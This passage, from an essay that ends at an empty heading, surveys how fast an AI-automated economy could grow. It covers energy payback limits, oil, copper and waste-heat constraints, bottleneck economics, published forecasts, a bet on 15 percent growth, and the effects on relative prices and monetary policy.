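Paul Christiano proposed a test for whether AI transforms the economy gradually. World output should double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and likewise for eight years and two years, and so on. AI Impacts looked for past exceptions, when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The industrial revolution was gradual in this sense, but the estimates for the earlier periods are too poor to draw many conclusions from.

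Binder's central case passes the test if energy output is used as a proxy for world output. The first doubling takes slightly more than four years, but growth is speeding up, so output would double within a four-year period that starts a few months later. A one-year doubling comes much later, if at all. With today's methods and half-year delays, the economy would take about 14 months to double even if it reinvested everything.

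An economy could fail the test without any sudden leap in technology if automation is fast enough. A reply in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI output simply adds to human output. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Four years before AI output reached 100, it was only about 1, so the total had just about doubled in those four years, and the economy barely passes.

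If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI output reached 50. Total output would have risen by only half in the previous four years, so the economy would not have doubled over four years before it began doubling in one. The dividing line is AI output that triples every year, or doubles about every seven and a half months. Binder's estimated doubling times for today's methods are longer than that, but most of his range of four to eight months for redesigned production is shorter.

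Another objection is that people who track doublings of output may notice a change too late. In an example from the debate over *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, US output doubles in 15 years and then again in 7. An observer might not conclude that a period of faster growth had begun until the end of the second doubling, and by then it could be too late to change course.

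### Energy payback time

Once the economy has the right mix of industries, energy may become the tightest limit on its growth. The energy payback time is how long an energy system takes to produce as much energy as its construction used. If the payback time is P and all the energy goes into building more of the system, then

maximum growth rate = 1 / P

and the doubling time is at least 0.693 × P. For today's solar panels, most estimates of P are about a year. Binder gets 1.6 years from the input-output tables for an economy that runs on solar electricity, which means it could not double in less than 13 months.

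Manufacturers build solar panels to last about 25 years, and most of their material is there to make them durable. Binder designed a system that would last one year. Its panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, and steel staples hold it to the ground. Two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, turn sunlight into electricity.

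Averaged over day and night, a square metre of this film would deliver about 40 watts, or 40 joules a second. Making it would take about 4 million joules, which the film alone would generate in little more than a day. Including batteries for the night, power converters and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the energy needed to make the whole system comes to 0.9 million joules for each watt delivered. At one joule a second, generating that much takes 10.4 days.

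The factories that make all this also take energy to build. In a slow economy they spread that energy over decades of production, but in a fast one most factories are new and have made little so far. Payback time therefore rises with the growth rate, r. Measured in days, Binder's estimate is

1/r = 10.4 + 154 × r

which gives a growth rate of 5.4 percent a day and a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in making materials and building factories raise it to 16 days. With longer or shorter power lines, with or without batteries, and with up to 12 days of delay at every step of the supply chain, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's do, it would be 32 days.

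This system exists only on paper, and Binder designed it and estimated the size of the factories with help from the AI model Claude. Manufacturers don't yet make two-layer perovskite cells at scale. The batteries need a catalyst that has worked for hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. The design also assumes abundant robot labour. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions whether even a very large number of highly capable AI workers could produce radically new technology within a couple of years, since a lack of skilled workers may not be the main obstacle.

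The limit of one doubling every few weeks also applies only to the energy system. In Binder's calculation without delays, completely free energy would shorten the whole economy's doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because the economy would still have to make steel and machine tools the way it does today. He thinks mining and smelting could speed up enough, but is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which have longer supply chains.

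An engineer who replied to *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests making everything smaller, because many industrial processes run five times as fast at a fifth of the size. The engineer roughly estimates that the economy could then double in about five weeks. But ovens, electric motors and anything that depends on the flow of heat don't follow this rule.

### Oil, metals and carbon emissions

Oil is the only major resource that would run short within the first few doublings. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that a third of past extraction went into building today's capital. Doubling that capital would take another 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including oil burned for other purposes in the meantime. A fivefold increase would take at least 2,500 billion, more than remains.

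There is much more natural gas and coal. People have used only about 16 percent of the recoverable gas, and even a tenfold increase in capital would leave some in the ground. Coal could support many more doublings.

Carbon emissions would become a problem much sooner. Burning fossil fuels now releases about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If fossil fuel use grew as fast as the economy, four doublings would raise this to about 600 billion tonnes a year. Three years at that rate would release roughly as much carbon dioxide as all the fossil fuels people have burned so far.

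*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment because its scale would outweigh any gains in efficiency. The arithmetic supports this as long as the economy burns fossil fuels. Halving emissions per unit of output offsets only one doubling, so after eight doublings emissions per unit would have to be 1/256 of their starting level to keep the total constant.

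Replacing fossil fuels would slow growth but not stop it. Ignoring construction delays and consumption, Binder's automated economy doubles in 10.5 months with fossil fuels at today's costs. At the costs he uses for 2030, it doubles in about 18 months on solar power with batteries and 17 months on nuclear power.

Among the common metals, copper is the main concern. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would take about as much again. Ore was about 2 percent copper in 1900 and is 0.5 percent now. Binder expects the poorest ore in use to fall to 0.37 percent in an economy twice as large and 0.15 percent in one ten times as large. At 0.15 percent, mines would need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper as today. Below about 0.1 percent, most copper atoms are bound inside ordinary rock, and extracting them might take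 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and both aluminium and iron are plentiful. Mining is also such a small part of the economy that costlier metals would lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year over the first several doublings. Some rarer metals, such as dysprosium, have no equally good substitute. Dysprosium is used in strong magnets for motors, and common alternatives to those magnets store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

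Binder's thin solar panels would use up the known reserves of caesium and iodine at about 100 terawatts (trillion watts), roughly five or six times the power the world uses now. Seawater contains more iodine, and he thinks a design without caesium should be possible. Covering all land with panels, along with their cables and converters, would take about 5.3 billion tonnes of copper. That is close to geologists' estimate of all the copper in deposits, including undiscovered ones.

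### Waste heat and the number of doublings left

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. World energy use of about 18 terawatts now adds about 0.035 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a warming effect of about 4 watts per square metre, which heat from energy use would match after almost seven doublings of energy use. This applies to nuclear power and to solar power sent down from space. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but they still add some because dark panels absorb more sunlight than most land does.

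Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that if energy use grows by about 1 percent a year, a planet like Earth becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, whatever the energy source. That is about 14 doublings of energy use, which would take seven years if each took six months. Naudé's much more speculative *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026) puts the heat limit less than 400 years away, or about 26 years after the invention of superintelligent AI.

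Binder's panels, at 40 watts per square metre, would deliver about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the land on Earth. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a higher limit for solar power on Earth, about 3,000 times today's energy use. The table shows the number of doublings from 18 terawatts to each limit.

| Limit | Power | Doublings | At 6 months each | At 2 years each |
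|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels on a tenth of all land | 600 terawatts | 5.1 | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| Heat from non-solar energy equals the effect of doubled carbon dioxide | 2,000 terawatts | 6.8 | 3.4 years | 14 years |
| Panels on all land | 6,000 terawatts | 8.4 | 4.2 years | 17 years |
| Forethought's limit for solar power on Earth | 54,000 terawatts | 11.6 | 5.8 years | 23 years |

The exact limit makes little difference to how long such fast growth can last. Covering all land would leave no room for farms, forests or cities, but keeping half of it free would remove only one doubling, or six months of growth. A limit nine times as high as Binder's would add about three doublings. At today's growth rate of 3.1 percent a year, 8.4 doublings would take almost 200 years.

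Using energy more efficiently would allow output to grow further, but not by much in heavy industry. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the chemical minimum of energy, so perfect efficiency would add about one doubling. Computing and services may have more room to improve. The value of output could also keep rising after energy use stops growing, if people came to want better things instead of more of them.

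Even so, the remaining doublings could make people far richer. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings and would fit on a tenth of the world's land if energy use grew in proportion to output.

To keep doubling after that, industry would have to expand into space. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to slow as it nears the limits of matter and energy on Earth, until industry can spread beyond the planet. Forethought estimates that solar power in space could provide about a billion times as much energy as solar power on Earth, enough for another 30 doublings. Those doublings would take 15 years at six months each, but none of Binder's estimates show that industry could grow that fast in space. An economy that doubles every six months would have to slow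 down within about six years or move most of its industry off the planet.

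## Why tasks that stay slow could hold growth down

An economy can double in months only if machines do nearly everything that production needs. A task that stays slow or scarce, and that other inputs can't replace well, can limit total output however fast the rest becomes. Economists call such tasks bottlenecks or weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between the two groups' growth forecasts to how seriously each takes weak links.

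### One slow hour in five

Suppose a product takes ten hours of work and machines can speed up eight of them. If that part becomes twice as fast, the eight hours become four, and the whole job takes six hours instead of ten. The same workers can then make 67 percent more. If output starts at 1, it is

Y = 1 / (0.8/A + 0.2)

where A is productivity in the automated part, which also starts at 1. The table shows output when A doubles every year. In the last two columns, engineers also automate half of the remaining slow work each year, and machines do it as fast as everything else they do.

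| Year | A | Output if the slow part stays at 20% | Growth | Output if the slow part halves each year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 67% | 1.82 | 82% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.50 | 50% | 3.48 | 91% |
| 3 | 8 | 3.33 | 33% | 6.81 | 96% |
| 4 | 16 | 4.00 | 20% | 13.5 | 98% |
| 5 | 32 | 4.44 | 11% | 26.8 | 99% |

Suppose a unit of output takes ten hours of work, two of them on tasks that stay slow. If those two hours never shrink, output never passes five times its starting level, even when the other eight hours fall to zero. If the slow part keeps shrinking, growth rises toward 100 percent a year.

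Even the first case begins with three years of growth above 30 percent. Epoch AI argues that automating only some tasks could also cause a short surge in growth across the whole economy, despite bottlenecks, especially if the automation took less than ten years.

### How high the ceiling is

The example assumes that every product needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, and that people freed from one kind can do the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It is zero when proportions are fixed, and there is no ceiling if it is 1 or more.

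Suppose a share s of equally important tasks stays slow while machines become infinitely productive at the rest. If the freed workers do nothing else, output can grow to

(1/s)^(σ/(1−σ))

times its starting level. If they all move to the slow tasks, and are as good at them as the people already there, the limit is

(1/s)^(1/(1−σ))

| σ | 20% of tasks slow, workers stay idle | 20% slow, workers move | 5% slow, workers stay idle | 5% slow, workers move |
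|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 125 | 625 | 8,000 | 160,000 |

Automation adds nothing to output if tasks must be done in fixed proportions and the workers it replaces stay idle. For example, if every operation needs a scan and a surgeon, unlimited free scans don't allow the same surgeons to operate on more patients. Output grows only if more people become surgeons.

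Economists usually put σ well below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* The default setting in Epoch AI's growth model, as Potlogea and Ho describe it, implies a σ of about 0.6. They found that even much tighter bottlenecks usually did not prevent fast growth in that model.

Computers provide some evidence for a low value. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet computers' share of income in US business fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, according to an earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti. If computing could easily replace other tasks, companies would have shifted toward it as it got cheaper, and its share would have risen.

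If σ is low, some spectacular technologies would raise output only modestly. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is lower. Conversable Economist reports a calculation by Charles Jones that replacing all cognitive labour, about a third of GDP, with infinitely productive machines would raise output by 19 percent. That result matches a σ of 0.3, whereas a σ of 0.5 would give a gain of 50 percent.

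In these calculations, the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, without any extra machinery, the gain would rise from 19 percent to about 48 percent, which is still less than one doubling.

### What past automation suggests

Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti studied US private business since 1950 and five separate industries. Official data cover output, labour and capital, but not which tasks machines do, so they asked ChatGPT to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. They call this measurement "heroic". By ChatGPT's estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

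In their account, a company automates a task once a machine costs no more than a worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87 percent of the productivity growth that followed, even if the tasks already automated had kept improving at the same pace. Most of that growth therefore came from moving tasks from people to machines, which shrank the slowly improving part of the economy.

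The 87 percent figure falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1. The results depend even more on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation was really half as fast as it estimated, the estimated minimum advantage of machines in private business drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti then project growth forward with a model in which automation also speeds up research, and new ideas lead to more automation. They assume that people get better at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year and that a fifth of output goes into new capital. They run it in two ways:

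- **The past continues.** Machines keep improving as they have in private business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with steady growth.
- **Every industry becomes like computing.** Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a newer run of this version reaches 13 percent by 2040.

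In the first version's baseline, growth rises very slowly toward 19 percent a year rather than settling near 2 percent. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to a low rate set by how fast people improve. The two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so we can't tell from today's data which one we are on.

In the often-quoted January 2026 draft, which used a σ of 0.5, output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and 19 percent higher by 2060 than it would be without the acceleration. The March version uses 0.3 and has gains of 3 and 13 percent, so changing σ made little difference once the model was refitted to history. The gain by 2040 rose much more, from 4 percent to 22 percent, when Jones and Tonetti assumed that AI gives research productivity a one-time 25 percent increase.

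Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that the data behind the historical trend stop between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by around 2030, and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. The blogger reads Jones's slow version as putting such robots in the 2040s or later, and attributes nearly all of the disagreement to that difference in timing.

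This is a fair objection to using the slow version as a forecast. A trend in which machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year can't show what happens if one technology can learn most of them. But the 2030 date is a guess about robots that don't yet exist. The blogger also says that σ stops mattering once human labour no longer limits growth. That is too strong, because energy or materials could limit growth instead, and how easily other things can replace them would matter just as much.

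### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion. They argue that five things must all be true for growth above 10 percent a year to arrive within the next 10 to 15 years:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, instead of on messy jobs, goods they value for human contact, or anything that needs scarce materials.
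3. Someone buys the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy a lot of economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

They don't present their baseline of 4 to 5 percent as a forecast, and they call the uncertainty enormous. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

History supports their doubts about the first condition. Electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, and self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after they first did well in a US government race, as Jones points out. AI could spread faster, since much of it reaches users over the internet, but robots and rebuilt factories can't be delivered that way.

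The second condition is the bottleneck argument stated in terms of spending. As a fast-growing sector's products get cheaper, the sector adds less to growth if people spend the money they save on products from slower sectors. Computing has followed this pattern since 2000. Relative prices, which the next section covers, strengthen the effect.

Bottlenecks also make the fourth condition more important. Jones notes that weak links may speed up the harm from AI even as they slow its benefits, because damage to one link can have severe effects. Someone who used AI to hack the financial system could disrupt businesses that have nothing to do with software.

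The fifth condition isn't always necessary. Binder's automated economy doubles in about a year with no new technology beyond automation itself. Explosive research matters more if automation is only partial, because growth then has to come from machines getting better or taking over more tasks.

Binder replies to the argument about bottlenecks that the economy can still expand twentyfold if one task in 20 stays unautomated. In the table of ceilings, the limit is twentyfold if proportions are fixed and all the freed workers move to the last task, or if σ is 0.5 and none of them move. At a σ of 0.3, the limit is 3.6 if the freed workers stay idle and 72 if they move. Twentyfold is a reasonable middle figure, but the lower figure of 3.6 would apply if few people could do the remaining work.

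His other reply is that slow adoption delays growth without stopping it. That answers people who think AI will never make us much richer, but Moll and Imas's prediction is about the next 10 to 15 years. An economy that expands twentyfold in 15 years has to grow by 22 percent a year. If the same expansion takes 50 years, growth averages 6 percent a year and may never reach 10 percent.

Part of this disagreement is about facts. The fast growth Binder describes begins when machines can do all the work in factories, mines and construction, and nobody knows when that will be. Moll and Imas doubt that companies will automate the whole economy within 15 years, even if AI becomes extremely capable. Data on how quickly businesses adopt robots, and on which jobs still need people afterwards, would narrow the disagreement.

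They also measure different things. Binder calculates how fast machines, metals and power plants could multiply, while Moll and Imas discuss GDP, which also includes haircuts, rent and nursing. Machinery and basic metals are less than 2 percent of US output, so if they doubled three times and nothing else grew, GDP would rise by at most 14 percent. An industrial boom could therefore be well under way while GDP growth was still in single digits. GDP growth would reach Binder's larger numbers only after the boom had spread to much of the economy.

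### Scenarios and forecasts for the next few years

Jones and Tonetti estimate the pace of automation from past data. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues instead choose three possible paces and calculate what each would do to the US economy by 2030. Anthropic published the model in September 2026. In the model, AI can affect only cognitive jobs, such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62 percent of workers. The table combines results from the model with details from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

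| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that use AI in 2030 | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP growth by 2030 | Less than half a point faster | About twice the normal rate | 15% a year |
| Unemployment in 2030 | 0.1 points higher | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |

Growth of 15 percent a year is more than seven times the current pace, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would probably require both self-improving AI and very quick adoption. The scenarios mostly diverge after 2027, so they would be hard to tell apart now.

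Jones helped write both this scenario and the projection of 2.5 percent growth by 2075. Bottlenecks slow growth in both models, but in the extreme scenario AI takes over work far faster than machines ever have. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, though they note some estimates are above 1. At 0.5, infinitely productive machines in a third of all tasks would raise output by 50 percent if the displaced workers stayed idle. The extreme scenario already has a gain of 32 percent by 2030, so growth of 15 percent probably couldn't last long unless AI kept taking over more tasks or many workers moved to other jobs.

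The model stops in 2030 mainly because it leaves out rapid advances in robotics. It also includes only a small effect of AI on research, and several reviewers thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technology. But the model could overstate growth because it leaves out the fall in spending that could follow if many people lost their jobs, which is part of Moll and Imas's third condition. Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for the scenarios, and some reviewers thought the extreme one was better read as a thought experiment.

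Published forecasts cover an even wider range. Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7 points. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists a 2023 McKinsey estimate of 0.1 to 0.6 points. At the high end of its list, Korinek and Suh estimate 18 points in a scenario where AI can do everything people can. Much of the range comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do, so the figures are not directly comparable.

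*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) contradicts Bayesian Investor's diagnosis that timing explains nearly everything. It surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial progress in AI by 2030 but GDP growth of only 2.5 percent a year. Experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

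The Bureau of Economic Analysis's second estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026 is an annual rate of 4.3 percent, which is within Moll and Imas's range of 4 to 5 percent. But quarterly rates vary widely, so one strong quarter is poor evidence about the next 15 years. It would take several years at that pace to show that the trend had changed.

### A bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026, five people bet a total of $300,000 on whether US real GDP per head will grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000.

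The fast-growth side wins if real GDP per head in any quarter is at least 15 percent above the highest level reached up to a year earlier. Using the earlier peak prevents them from winning on a rebound from a deep recession. The figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and only humans count as population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. If growth is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the bettors will wait for the Bureau's third estimate. They will adjust the payments for inflation, but nobody has put money aside, so they are relying on one another's honour.

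Each dollar bet on fast growth could win four, so that side breaks even if the chance of fast growth is 20 percent. An extra dollar would probably matter less to the bettors if everyone had become much richer, so they might have wanted better odds than their beliefs alone would require. The odds therefore don't show exactly what they believe. MacAskill's case is different because, if he wins, Moll would pay a charity that works on AI safety or other catastrophic risks.

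The deadline makes the bet hard for the fast-growth side to win. Growth in Jones's faster simulation reaches only 13 percent, and not until 2040. Even in the extreme Anthropic scenario, where total GDP grows 15 percent in 2030, growth per head would fall slightly short that year if population was still growing. In his Marginal Revolution post *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, Alex Tabarrok takes Moll's side but calls the disagreement genuine and important. Moll could win even if AI transformed the economy. He would still win if income per head grew 10 percent a year from 2027 through 2033, which would nearly double it.

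## Which prices would fall and which would rise

If an economy doubled every year, some things would become far cheaper. A relative price is what one thing costs in terms of another, such as the number of haircuts that cost as much as a car. That ratio depends mostly on how hard each is to produce. The general price level is the average price of everything in money, and it depends largely on how much money people spend. A central bank can steer the price level but has little influence on relative prices.

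### Cost disease

Suppose a car costs $30,000 and a haircut costs $30, so a car costs as much as 1,000 haircuts. Automation then halves the cost of making cars five times, while barbers work no faster and money wages stay the same. A haircut still costs $30, but a car now costs about $940, or about 31 haircuts. Measured in cars, a haircut has become 32 times as expensive.

Economists call this cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. As *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* explains, he assumed that wages in every sector rise with productivity in the fast-improving one. A barber who could earn more in a car factory will leave unless the barbershop also pays more, and it can pay more only by charging more. If both products need nothing but labour, then

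price of a haircut / price of a car = cars made per worker / haircuts given per worker

The price of a car relative to a haircut doesn't depend on the money wage. If money wages had risen 32-fold instead of staying the same, the car would still cost $30,000 and the haircut would cost $960, so a car would again cost as much as 31 haircuts.

Past prices fit the argument well. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus (2008) used data on US industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that relative prices clearly rose in industries with little technological progress. This would affect government budgets, because public services need more labour than most private production. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) presents a model in which the cost of providing these services rises as labour becomes more expensive compared with machines.

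But Baumol's argument relies on the fast-improving industries still hiring people. If machines did all the factory work, barbers couldn't leave for factory jobs, and their pay would depend on how much customers would pay for a human barber. If most customers were happy with a robot, haircuts would get cheaper along with cars.

### What limits the supply of each good

Whether something gets cheaper depends mostly on what stops people from producing more of it.

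| Kind of good | What limits supply | Likely price, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | Machines, materials and energy | Falls, perhaps after an early rise |
| Energy and computing | Power plants, grids and chip factories | Falls once capacity catches up with demand |
| Human attention | The number of people and their time | Rises where customers insist on a person |
| Land and location | Geography | Rises unless people find substitutes |
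| Permits and other legal rights | Governments and courts | Rises if the number of permits stays fixed |
| Goods valued for rank | Only a few people can come first | Can stay high however much people produce |

According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the price of work that machines can do falls toward the cost of the energy and computing it uses. Computing has been getting cheaper for decades, but that trend can reverse for a while. In *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, a June 2026 interview with the two economists, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since. He thinks the price rose because smarter AI models have made computing more valuable.

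Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows that the rent on a fixed stock of computer chips can fall almost to zero if better technology lets those chips meet all the demand for computing. The rent lasts only while people want more computing than the chips can deliver.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people will pay extra for human attention. *What will be scarce?*, by Imas, describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent and that of an AI-made print by 21 percent. Imas also cites an estimate that rising incomes account for more than three-quarters of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services, and changes in relative prices for about a quarter. So people might spend more on teachers, nurses and performers simply because they were richer.

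The art experiment compares prints that do the same job, however, so it can't show how much people would pay for a human doctor or driver if the machine were much better and cost a thirtieth as much. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) adds that enjoying human services takes time, which people might prefer to spend on better entertainment made by machines. Companies also invent substitutes for popular products. Coca-Cola's original drink made up more than half of US soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth now, mostly because buyers have many more drinks to choose from.

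Legal limits can keep a price high even when production is cheap. A patented drug may cost almost nothing to make, but nobody may sell it without the patent holder's permission. Fair Observer gives the examples of water rights in the arid western United States and land with planning permission near power lines. Governments can issue more permits whenever they choose, though, which they can't do with coastline.

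People want some goods in order to have more of them than others do. Forethought's examples include weapons, marketing and legal services. If both sides in a lawsuit hire twice as many lawyers, neither gains an advantage, but either would be at a disadvantage if it alone went back to the old number. Total spending on such goods could therefore hold up even as they became plentiful. It would fall if buying more stopped affecting who wins, as might happen in court once both sides had made every argument worth making.

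### Why land can keep pace with the economy

Suppose people always spend the same share of their money on the use of land. Then

rent per hectare = land's share of spending × total spending / number of hectares

The supply of land is fixed, so rent doubles whenever total spending doubles. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo argued that because land is scarce, growth benefits landlords more than anyone else.

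The historical evidence only partly supports him. *No Price Like Home*, by Knoll, Schularick and Steger, collects house prices for 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012. It calculates land prices by removing construction costs, assuming that land makes up half the value of a house. Adjusted for inflation, land prices rose 7.5-fold between 1950 and 2012, while construction costs rose only 1.5-fold. US output grew about sevenfold over the same period, so land prices roughly kept pace.

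The real price of land, however, stayed flat until the First World War, fell between the wars and didn't recover until the 1970s, although population and incomes had grown substantially. Knoll and colleagues find that the real price of farmland has a little more than doubled since 1900, a small fraction of the growth in output. Farmers learned to grow more food on less land, and railways and cars probably made land for housing less scarce by opening up cheap land outside cities.

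In Song's model, automation raises land rents if it leads people to spend less in total on manufactured goods. Suppose it halves the price of these goods. If people buy less than twice as many, they have more money left to bid for land, so rents rise. If they buy more than twice as many, they have less left and rents fall. Even then, land becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods, at least in the simplest version of the model, where everyone is alike. The model has only one scarce good and leaves out new construction, so it can't predict what a plot in a particular city would cost.

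Very fast industrial growth would also increase the demand for land, because solar panels would compete with farms and towns for space.

### Prices during the build-out

Physical goods could become more expensive before they became cheap, as Binder expects, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. A household that wanted a new kitchen would compete with robot factories for steel, motors and builders. Higher prices would make it profitable to restart idle factories, and he thinks more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. Haircuts would then cost more too, through Baumol's mechanism, because barbershops would have to compete with those factories for workers.

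The shortages would probably end at different times. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, machinery and metals expand fastest and electricity slowest. His model doesn't include prices, but goods whose supply expands first should generally get cheaper first. Machine tools might then be expensive for only a year or so, and electricity for several years.

This has already begun on a small scale. Franklin Templeton's *Moving the goalposts* describes soaring prices for memory chips and graphics processors, though the investment firm expects them to reach consumers gradually because people can put off buying electronics. In a speech, Philip Lane of the European Central Bank cites simulations in which AI raises US electricity prices by 8.6 percent by 2030 (Lane, 2026, *AI and monetary policy*).

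Lane gives another reason for prices to rise early. People who expect AI to make them richer might start spending more before the extra goods exist. He thinks this effect would be much weaker if people waited to see what happened to their own incomes, or if most of the gains went to owners of capital, who save more.

Central bankers disagree about how these forces will balance. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US Federal Reserve, argues that AI will hold inflation down, according to *From AI productivity to disinflation* (Thiagarajan, Mocuta and Im, 2026). His vice chair, Philip Jefferson, warned in February 2026 that demand for data centres "could raise inflation temporarily", as GlobeSt's *Trump's Fed Pick Faces Skepticism Over AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reports. Both could be right, since Jefferson was talking about the construction boom and Warsh's argument depends on the higher productivity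 that may follow it.

### The general price level

None of this determines the average price of everything in money. For that, economists start from an identity:

money × velocity = prices × output

Total spending equals the money supply times velocity, the number of times a year that people spend the average dollar on newly produced goods and services. If output doubles in a year and total spending stays flat, the average price must halve. To keep inflation at 2 percent, the target of many central banks, spending has to rise to 2.04 times its previous level.

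| Output growth in a year | Change in prices if spending stays flat | Spending growth needed for 2% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | −3% | 5.2% |
| 30% | −23% | 33% |
| 100% | −50% | 104% |
| 300% | −75% | 308% |

Individual prices could change greatly even if inflation averaged 2 percent. Suppose people spend half their money on cars and half on haircuts, and the number of cars doubles every year while the number of haircuts stays the same. At 2 percent average inflation, cars would get 28 percent cheaper each year and haircuts 44 percent more expensive, so someone who mostly bought services would find it hard to believe that inflation was low.

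### What a central bank would have to do

Central banks mostly influence spending through interest rates. When they lower rates, people and businesses borrow more, and commercial banks create new money by lending it. A central bank can also create money itself and use it to buy bonds. Countries with very high inflation have doubled their money supply in a year, so doing this isn't technically difficult, but knowing how much money to create would be much harder.

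Suppose a central bank wants 2 percent inflation and expects output to double in a year, so it arranges for spending to grow 2.04-fold. If output grows by only 50 percent, prices rise by 36 percent. In an economy expected to grow by 3 percent, getting half the expected growth would add only about 1.5 percentage points to inflation. The central bank could adjust during the year, but it would need much faster and better data than it has now.

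Velocity could also change. If businesses could earn very high returns by building robots, people would hold as little cash as possible and spend it sooner. The money supply would then have to grow more slowly than total spending.

Elon Musk has argued that if AI and robots produce vastly more goods, "you actually MUST issue dollars to people" to stop inflation from collapsing, according to Statement's *Can AI Really Bring Back Cheap Money?*. Keeping prices stable would indeed require much more spending. But a government wouldn't have to give the new money to the public, because the central bank could buy bonds with it or banks could lend it to businesses. Who receives the money is mainly a question of who should share in the gains.

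### If prices were allowed to fall

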